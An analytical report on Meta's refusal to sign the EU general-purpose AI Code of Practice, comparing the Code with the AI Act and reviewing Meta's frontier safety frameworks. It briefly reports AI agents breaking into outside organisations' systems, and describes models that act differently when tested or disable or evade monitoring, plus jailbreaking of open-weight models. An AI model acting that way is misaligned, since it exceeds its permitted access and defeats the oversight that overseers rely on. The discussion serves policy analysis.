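# Meta's refusal to sign the EU code for general-purpose AI, and its view of AI regulation

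## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and Meta's refusal to sign the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of large AI models can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Eight days later Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the Llama family of language models, announced that it would not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed. Meta still has not signed, but the AI Act applies to it anyway.

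The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, to uses with little or no risk. A large language model fits badly into that scheme because it has no single use. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Those rules, the only ones the Code covers, began to apply on 2 August 2025.

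### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 of the Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its size. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

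Constantin (2026) explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, that providers of open-source models are exempt from only part of Article 53. They are excused from the documentation duties if the licence is genuinely free and the model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture and usage information are public. They must still have a copyright policy and provide the training summary.

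Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The open-source exemption does not cover these models, so a provider that publishes the weights of one must still meet all the duties in both articles.

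What puts a model in the upper tier is, in the first instance, arithmetic. The law presumes systemic risk when the computation that went into training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also place a model below the line in the upper tier on other grounds. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training text can estimate where it falls:

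training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in July 2024, makes a good worked example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

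6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The formula is a rule of thumb, but no plausible error in it would bring the estimate below the threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would reach the threshold at about 107 billion parameters, so one with 70 billion would take roughly 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay in the lower tier.

Llama 3.1 405B is thus an upper-tier model, even though anyone can download its weights. Meta has time to comply, because models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to the timetable in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025, TechRepublic).

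### Where the Code came from

The Act's duties are broad. It requires companies to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk, for example, but does not specify which tests engineers should run or when the results are good enough. The Code is meant to supply that detail. The Commission gave the drafting to outside specialists in September 2024. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025), there were 13 independent experts, who took input from more than 1,000 stakeholders in industry, academia and civil society. The Code missed its planned publication date of 2 May 2025, and the final text appeared about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

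The Code has three chapters, and the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* matches each to an article of the Act. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form on which a provider documents its model. The Copyright chapter offers ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy. Both relate to Article 53 and so concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter relates to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models. It directs them to set up a framework for finding and managing risks. Meta already had its own version of such a framework.

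Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance another way. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must find their own way to show they meet them. Kroet reported for Euronews, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, that breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of Meta's size, 3% of turnover is the higher amount.

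### Kaplan's statement

Meta objected to the Code while the drafters still had another draft to publish. On 4 February 2025 Joel Kaplan, who had just replaced Nick Clegg as the company's head of global policy, gave a live-streamed interview at a Meta-hosted event in Brussels. He said the draft Code added rules beyond the AI Act that were "frankly, unworkable", and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, also reported Kaplan's wider argument that Europe would do better with an open approach to AI and closer work with American companies, since otherwise "the only winner will be China". In its summary of the interview, *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025), Meta called the EU's approach to technology regulation "overbearing" and presented open-source AI as the way for Europe to unlock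 its potential.

Kaplan announced Meta's refusal in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, which Bloomberg Law reported the same day in *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). In the post, reprinted by TipRanks in *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*, he wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that this overreach would "throttle" the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that hope to build products on them.

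In his LinkedIn post, Kaplan did not identify which chapters or measures of the Code go beyond the Act, or which articles they exceed, though Meta may well have had a list. Anyone can check that charge, at least in part, by comparing the two texts. The charge that the Code creates uncertainty is harder to assess, because the Commission offers the Code as a source of certainty. One possible reading is that signatories take on a second set of written commitments, whose meaning the AI Office will work out over time, while companies that don't sign have only the Act to interpret, but Kaplan did not say this.

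Kaplan's post cites other opponents of the regulation instead of specific clauses. "Businesses and policymakers across Europe" had spoken out against it, he wrote, and 44 of Europe's largest businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, had signed a letter asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, which Silicon Canals described as a coalition of more than 120 industrial leaders and AI innovators. Press counts of the signatures differ slightly. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported 46 executives, among them the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, while Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported nearly 50. The signatories asked for simpler rules and a two-year pause in the Act's duties for general-purpose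 models and high-risk systems. They said that "unclear, overlapping" regulation threatened Europe's competitiveness.

The Commission refused within a day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July, "There is no grace period, there is no pause," according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

The letter gives Kaplan's case some support. It shows that American technology companies were not alone in worrying about European AI rules, and several of its signatories are the kind of business that Kaplan predicted the rules would stunt. But it is weak evidence about the Code. The executives published the letter on 3 July, a week before the Commission released the Code's final text, and they asked for a pause in the Act. A company can want the law delayed and still conclude that, if the law is coming anyway, signing the Code is the easier way to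 comply with it. Mistral signed both the letter and the Code.

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission announced 26 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Mistral's signature is the most awkward for Meta because Mistral is also known for publishing its models' weights.

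Google signed the Code even though it agreed with much of what Kaplan had said. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, wrote that the final version had come closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe. Since Google signed despite this concern, a general belief that European rules slow innovation cannot fully explain Meta's refusal.

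Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and a developer might expect it to be the most demanding. Meta could also have signed part of the Code but did not.

By September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. All the large companies from the first announcement were still on the list, along with smaller developers such as Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Pleias. Meta was not on it, and neither were Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers of open-weight models. Meta was the only leading American model developer that had signed no part of the Code.

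### Meta's position since the refusal

As of early December 2026, Meta has shown no sign of changing its mind about the Code. In March 2026 it restated its wider argument in a 44-page response to a Commission consultation on the EU's digital rules. Meta (2026) called Europe's regulatory framework "a primary cause" of Europe's decline in digital competitiveness and again cited the letter from the EU AI Champions Initiative. On the AI Act, it asked for narrower high-risk categories and objected to the number of bodies with overlapping roles. It also pointed out that by early 2026, 19 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming their national authorities.

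That submission is more concrete than the LinkedIn post because it lists products that reached Europeans late or in reduced form. Meta held back its AI assistant in the EU for nearly 18 months, which it attributed to regulatory uncertainty, and then launched it in March 2025 as a text-only chatbot. The assistant on its Ray-Ban glasses came a year late. Users did lose out, but this is weak evidence about the Code, because the chatbot launched four months before the Commission published the Code and five months before the duties for general-purpose models applied.

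The best-documented case in the list concerns data protection. Meta paused a plan to train AI on its users' public posts after objections from the Irish regulator and the campaign group NOYB, and the matter went to the European Data Protection Board. Meta wrote that, after a delay of about a year, the board approved the legal mechanism the company had originally proposed. Such an experience would give any company reason to be wary of open-ended commitments whose meaning a regulator decides later. But this argument is about how European authorities behave, and it would apply to the Act's own duties as much as to the Code.

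In its submission, Meta cited a count of notable AI models for 2024 that credited the United States with 40, China with 15 and the EU with 3. The EU was far behind before any duty for general-purpose models took effect, so the count is not evidence for or against Kaplan's prediction about the effects of those duties.

In July 2026, Meta signed a different EU code. Reinisch (2026), the company's head of public policy for Europe, announced the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, and Meta appears on the list of signatories that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November. This code supports Article 50 of the Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days*, does not cover model documentation, copyright policy or systemic risk. Meta's signature rules out one explanation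 of its 2025 refusal, that it rejects voluntary EU codes on principle. Reinisch described working with the AI Office to keep the labelling rules practical, but warned against "additional regulatory complexity for providers".

Staying outside the general-purpose Code became riskier in August 2026. The AI Office gained its power to enforce the duties on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, read the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55.

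Meta has become less committed to the open releases on which Kaplan's case for Europe rested. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of its new line of models, without publishing the weights. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta had not decided whether to publish its weights, and in October it did not say what it would do with those of Muse Wonder, its most capable model. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) says this choice decides Meta's duties under the AI Act, which would be right for a smaller model but probably not for Muse Wonder. By Meta's account, Muse Wonder matches the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a model of that class in 2026 almost certainly took more computation to train than Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024. If so, it is in the upper tier, where the open-source exemption does not apply, and Meta must meet all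 the duties of Articles 53 and 55 whether or not it publishes the weights.

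## The text of the Code compared with the text of the AI Act

Signing the Code would have committed Meta to one way of carrying out its duties under Articles 53 and 55. Kaplan complained that the Code goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and creates legal uncertainty.

The first complaint is about how the text of the Code compares with the text of the Act. The Code adds to a duty in the Act if a provider could carry out that duty without doing what the Code requires. Otherwise, the Code only explains the duty in more detail.

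The Code's length does not show whether it goes beyond the AI Act. The four duties in the Act's *Article 55* take up less than a page. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) implements them in a Safety and Security chapter of 40 pages and ten commitments. But Article 56 requires a code to cover the measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, so the chapter had to be detailed.

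### The safety framework and the model report

Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". A signatory of the Code does this through two documents.

One document the Code requires is a company-wide safety framework. It describes when the company will test its models, what level of dangerous capability calls for stronger safeguards, and who is responsible. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, and review the framework at least once a year.

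The other is a report on each model, due by the day of release. It contains the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the results of all relevant evaluations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

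Most of this spells out the duty. A company needs some method to assess risks and a written record to show a regulator that it did so. Article 53 already requires technical documentation that includes evaluation results. The main difference is that a provider hands over the Article 53 documentation when the AI Office requests it, while a signatory delivers its framework and model reports without being asked. Samwald and colleagues cite Article 56(5), which concerns reporting by companies that have joined a code, as part of the legal basis for both documents. Automatic delivery is therefore at least partly a result of joining the code.

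A provider that doesn't sign the Code may still be expected to report proactively. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission issued guidelines on the general-purpose rules on 18 July 2025, the day of Kaplan's post. The Commission wrote there that it expects proactive reporting from providers of systemic-risk models, whether they comply through a code or by other means.

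Some items in the model report go further than Article 55. Signatories describe the techniques they plan to use to develop the model over the next six months. They also report developments that could change the risks from AI more widely, such as "scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving model capabilities". (A scaling law relates a model's performance to factors such as its size or the computation used to train it.) Early warning of this kind is useful to a regulator, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies submit. But a company could assess and reduce the risks of a finished model without disclosing its research plans, so Kaplan's objection has some merit here.

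The Code also bars a signatory from developing or releasing a model unless it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Article 55 does not state this rule, but a provider that released a model despite risks it found unacceptable would seem to breach the article's duty to "mitigate" them. The signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that the Code does not prescribe the risk levels or the safeguards attached to them.

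### Independent evaluators

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, and to try to make them misbehave, using standardised methods that reflect "the state of the art". It does not specify who should test them. The Act's preamble, which explains the law but imposes no duties, mentions internal or independent external testing, as appropriate.

The Code requires both the company's own staff and outside evaluators to test the model. Outside testing is not required if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that met the Code's conditions, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. After release, the company must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning where that exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company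 cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The requirement for outside evaluation is the clearest addition in the Code. A provider with a competent internal team could satisfy the wording of Article 55 without using outside evaluators. Supporters of the requirement can argue that a company has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe, and the drafters could reasonably think that "state of the art" evaluation includes a check against that. This is a good argument for the policy, but it stretches the wording of Article 55, and Meta would be entitled to contest that reading.

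### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Samwald and colleagues specify four time limits for this. Three of these match the limits that Article 73 of the Act sets for a different group, the providers of high-risk AI systems.

| What the model led to | Initial report under the Code | Limit for high-risk systems in Article 73 |
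|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the first report only has to include what the company knows. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

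Meta could fairly object to the exact numbers, because the legislators set deadlines in Article 73 and chose not to in Article 55. But "undue delay" has to mean some number of days in practice, and borrowing the Act's own figures was about the most cautious way for the drafters to choose it. Only the cybersecurity row is really new. Even there, the Commission's guidelines treat serious breaches of this kind as reportable under Article 55 for every provider, so a company that refuses the Code avoids the five-day limit but still has to report.

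### The named risks

Every signatory must examine its systemic-risk models for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is much vaguer than the Code's list. It covers significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". The preamble's examples include weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. Harmful manipulation has weaker support, since the nearest example is disinformation. On the whole, though, the Code's list makes the duty easier to carry out, because a company with only the definition would have to guess which risks the AI Office had in mind.

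Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they have to consider include major accidents, public mental health, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". They have to pursue only the risks that turn out to fit the Act's definition. A company might well find the list sprawling, though its breadth comes from that definition.

### Copyright

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, every provider must have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright". In particular, the policy must respect rightsholders' opt-outs. EU law allows companies to mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has reserved that right.

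The Code's measures on web crawling stay close to the text of the AI Act. Signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, the standard file in which website owners list the pages crawlers should leave alone. They must not get around paywalls and must skip sites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. A provider would struggle to respect opt-outs and use only lawfully accessible content without taking most of these steps.

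The measure on outputs comes closer to exceeding what the AI Act requires. Signatories must adopt "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop a model from reproducing its training material unlawfully, including when another company has built the model into its own product. The only example of compliance that Article 53 singles out concerns data collection. But a model that recites a protected novel can also infringe copyright, and a copyright compliance policy that ignored this would be seriously incomplete. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) observes that the Act seems to require only a provider's best efforts, while many national copyright laws impose strict liability. A signatory can therefore follow the measure and still be held liable for infringement.

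Signatories must also name a contact person for rightsholders and handle their complaints. Article 53 contains no such requirements, though meeting them would cost a company of Meta's size little.

xAI's partial signature is a useful comparison. It accepted the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the outside evaluators and the disclosure of research plans, and left out the chapters on copyright and transparency. A company that objected to the safety chapter could have done the reverse. The Transparency chapter is particularly hard to describe as overreach, since Crowell & Moring noted that signatories "may choose" whether to use its standard form. Meta turned that chapter down as well. Objections to particular measures can't explain this unless Meta had some against the transparency form too.

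### Open-weight models

The rules are hardest on a company that publishes the weights of a very capable model. Much of the difficulty comes from the Act, because its open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Code also calls for safeguards that withstand "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", taking into account how the company releases the model. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it without the filters a company uses on its own servers. If the risks later prove unacceptable, the Code's remedies include withdrawing or recalling the model, but the company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

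Monitoring is also harder when other people run the model on their own computers. A company that hosts its model can look for misuse in its logs, but otherwise the company has to rely on user reports, public forums, software repositories and the press. Article 55 requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to keep track of serious incidents, so Meta would face this problem even without the Code.

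Samwald and colleagues made allowances for open weights elsewhere in the Code. Publishing the weights can count as giving outside evaluators access. The commitment to protect a model against theft ends once its weights are public, and it does not apply to a model less capable than an existing open-weight model. The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the Act has no such exception, so the Code requires less than the text of the Act on this point.

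The best argument for Meta is that, to a company committed to open release, the combined effect of the rules could look like an indirect ban. For a sufficiently dangerous model, an honest assessment under the Code could show that no available safeguard would still work once the weights were released, and the company would then have to keep them private. The Code lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as an example of a safeguard. But this outcome depends on the model really being that dangerous, and in that case the Act's own duty to mitigate the risk would also favor keeping the weights private.

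The open-source exemption does apply to smaller models, but only with the right licence. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the licence must grant the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including a requirement to obtain further permission when monthly users exceed a certain number.

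Llama's terms closely match that description. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* and *Llama 3.2 Community License* both require a company to ask Meta for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. In a May 2025 letter to the Commission, the Open Source Initiative (2025) complained that AI of this kind is free and open only "until a business wants to compete with them". The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Meta could argue that a clause affecting a few giant companies leaves the licence free for everyone else. On the Commission's reading, however, Llama models do not qualify for the exemption even when they are far below the systemic-risk threshold.

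### Whether the Code creates uncertainty

The Commission answered Kaplan's second charge with its assessment of 1 August 2025. It and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the assessment covered twelve commitments and tied the measures on incidents and cybersecurity to specific parts of Article 55. Signatories also got practical advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that, until August 2026, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

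The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients that the Code "does not provide legal certainty", because its text states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The Code's wording also supports Kaplan's position. The safety chapter defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what the industry accepts as best practice. A framework that met this standard in 2025 might fail it in 2027 even if the Code's text stayed the same. Signatories also agree to read the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office, presumably including future guidance.

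The Act is no clearer than the Code. Article 55 also relies on "state of the art", along with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and reports without "undue delay", and it defines none of them. A company that refuses the Code is still bound by these phrases, but without the numbers, lists and procedures that narrow them. The Commission is therefore right that signing reduces uncertainty on most points, even if it cannot remove it. This does not hold where the Code adds a duty, such as outside evaluation. A signatory that skips this evaluation without a valid exception has broken a written commitment, while a company that never signed can argue that its internal tests were enough.

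### Proving compliance without the Code

Article 55 requires a company that has not signed the Code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Article 53 contains the same rule for the duties that apply to all providers. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company do a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the Code. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

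The strongest point in Kaplan's favour is that if the AI Office measures everyone against the Code, the Code's additions to the Act will affect companies that never agreed to them. Meta, for example, would have to explain why it had no outside evaluators, even though Article 55 does not mention any. It could still argue that its own approach is adequate, which signatories have much less freedom to do.

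Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines, demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information.

The first requests went out on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reported more than 30 recipients in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and said the copyright requests went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their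 training data. If that number is right, at least nine recipients had not signed the Code, since it had only 22 signatories, including xAI. Meta is a likely recipient, but neither it nor the Commission appears to have confirmed this.

Signing the Code has not spared other companies the AI Office's scrutiny. In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Commission is also preparing for long cases, with draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum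 of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 into compliance under the deadline for older models, and the guidelines do not require it to retrain either. The Muse models came later, so if Meta offers them in the EU, its duties apply from the day of release.

Meta has sometimes withheld models from European developers. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not grant individuals or companies based in the EU the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta attributed this to "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. The restriction predates the final Code, so it is evidence about the effects of the Act rather than the Code, and only if Meta's account of its motives is accurate.

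The restriction may not exempt Meta from the Act, because it does not apply to Europeans who use a product that contains the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer remains responsible for a model that reaches the EU inside someone else's product unless the developer has clearly ruled out that use, and Meta's policy expressly allows it.

Meta does not appear to have published a gap analysis or any other account of how it meets Articles 53 and 55. For the safety duties, the obvious starting point would be the framework Meta already had when the Code came out.

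## Meta's own safety framework and how it has been applied

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by leading developers to manage the worst risks of their most advanced models. To carry them out, Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework the following February, five months before the final Code appeared.

Meta's framework starts with six "catastrophic outcomes" that the company wants to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each one, Meta's staff and outside experts write at least one threat scenario describing how someone could use a model to carry out an essential part of the catastrophe. They then list the abilities the model would need, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology, and test for them.

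Meta includes an outcome on the list only if the company can trace and simulate a plausible path to it, its effects would be devastating, nobody can already achieve it with existing tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta then gives the model one of three ratings. A model is "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, in which case Meta stops development. It is "high" if it gives significant uplift (improvement in someone's ability to do a harmful task) towards a scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out, and Meta does not release it. A model that gives no significant uplift is "moderate", and Meta can release it.

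Meta's reason for this design is that an ability can look dangerous on a test and still not help anyone cause a catastrophe. A company that restricted every model with advanced knowledge of chemistry, for example, would hold back a lot of useful science.

### Rating a model that can break into a company

In one of the cyber scenarios, a model working without human help breaks into a well-defended corporate network that has all available security updates installed.

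Meta first tests whether an early version of the model can reliably solve difficult capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. If it can't, training continues. If it performs like a professional, Meta tests whether it can get into a simulated network, find the company's trade secrets and copy them out for much less than a criminal would pay for the same service on the black market.

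The model's rating still depends on what other models can do. Meta defines "uniquely enabling" to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If no other model can carry out the attack, and Meta has no safeguard that prevents it, the model is critical. But if a rival has already released a model that can do the same, criminals could use that one, so Meta's model is not critical.

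The model may not qualify as high either, because Meta reserves that rating for models that do not enable anyone to carry out a scenario, and this one does. Read literally, Meta's definitions exclude the model from high because it is too capable and from critical because it is not unique enough. Meta would presumably rely on measuring uplift instead, but its uplift studies compare people who have the new model with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If the comparison group can use the rival's model, the measured uplift could be small, and Meta could rate its own model moderate and release it.

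There is a reasonable argument for judging a model this way, because withholding it prevents little harm if criminals can get an equally good one elsewhere, and everyone else loses its benefits. But this argument holds only if the other model is equally easy to misuse. A model that a rival runs on its own servers, with filters and monitoring, is harder to misuse than one whose weights anyone can download, and Meta's definition does not address the difference. If every developer used this test, one careless release could also justify every later release.

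If no rival model can do it, Meta's model looks critical. Meta then pauses development, limits access to a few experts, tries to reduce the risk, and looks for other barriers between the model and a catastrophe. Its experts might conclude that a real company's security staff would notice the intruder before the data got out. Meta would then add a scenario in which the attacker also has to evade those staff, and test the model again. If the model failed, Meta could lower its rating to high under the revised framework and resume development, but still could not release it. If the experts found no further barrier, development would stay on hold until Meta had identified adequate safeguards.

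This procedure makes sense for biological weapons, because an attacker needs more than laboratory knowledge. It makes less sense for the network attack, because the threat scenario is almost identical to the catastrophic outcome and it is hard to see what barrier would be left. In either case, Meta would be changing the test after its model had passed it, would have a commercial interest in the result, and would not need agreement from anyone outside the company.

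### Weaknesses of the 2025 version

All six outcomes involve people misusing a model, not a model escaping its developers' control. Meta mentioned deception by models, but as something that could make test results unreliable. It argued for concentrating on the most urgent dangers instead of spreading its efforts across theoretical ones.

The framework also contains no numerical thresholds. Meta explained in a footnote that model tests are not yet reliable enough to measure uplift in exact numbers. Instead, experts weigh the evidence and senior managers approve the rating. Meta's reason is fair up to a point, since a score on one test is weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the model in practice. But without numerical thresholds, an outsider with all the test results still can't tell whether Meta applied its rules correctly.

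The problem is worst at the border between high and critical risk. A model that helps an attacker with every step may look much the same in a test as one that carries out the attack, but Meta has to stop developing only the second.

### The 2026 version

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the original on 7 April 2026, the day before the company launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is mostly right, although the new instructions for the two upper ratings sound weaker.

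| Rating | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development if the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations if further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| High | Do not release if the model gives significant uplift | Deploy with mitigations if deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
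| Moderate | Release if the model gives no significant uplift | Deploy if the model could not substantially contribute to a scenario |

The phrase "substantially contribute" tightens the framework most. It means the model is "a material factor" in the outcome, which can be true even if a rival's model would have done just as well. Meta also changed its test of whether an outcome is new. It now asks whether people could achieve the outcome with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Under the old wording, an outcome could have come off the list because other companies' models had made it easy. Meta still uses the old baseline in its definition of uplift studies, where the comparison group has existing AI models.

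The new version adds loss of control as a third area of risk. Meta looks for two kinds of failure. The first is losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, either because AI development outpaces Meta's testing or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The second is losing the ability to monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitoring or learns to evade it.

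Meta also promised to publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model it releases, and a description of how it intends each model to behave. It named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as responsible for the ratings. The framework now applies to any model that is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models, or that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.

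The change from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations" is the clearest loosening. Its practical effect is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 version already allowed development to resume once Meta had identified adequate safeguards. The new version is stricter about those safeguards, requiring Meta to have put them in place and validated them. But the old version required Meta to pause first, and a reader could tell whether it had. The new version's table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The accompanying text is firmer and requires Meta to reduce the risk to moderate or lower, but Meta decides which to follow if the two conflict.

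In the network scenario, the target no longer has to be fully patched. It needs only the security typical for its kind, so a less capable model could meet the description. But the attack must now cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and Meta gives no figure for either.

Meta published numerical criteria for judging a model's risk fourteen months after arguing that evaluation could not support fixed numbers. It rates a model's cyber risk as moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high until it has taken harder tests. For biological weapons, Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when the requests use common tricks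 to get around its safeguards.

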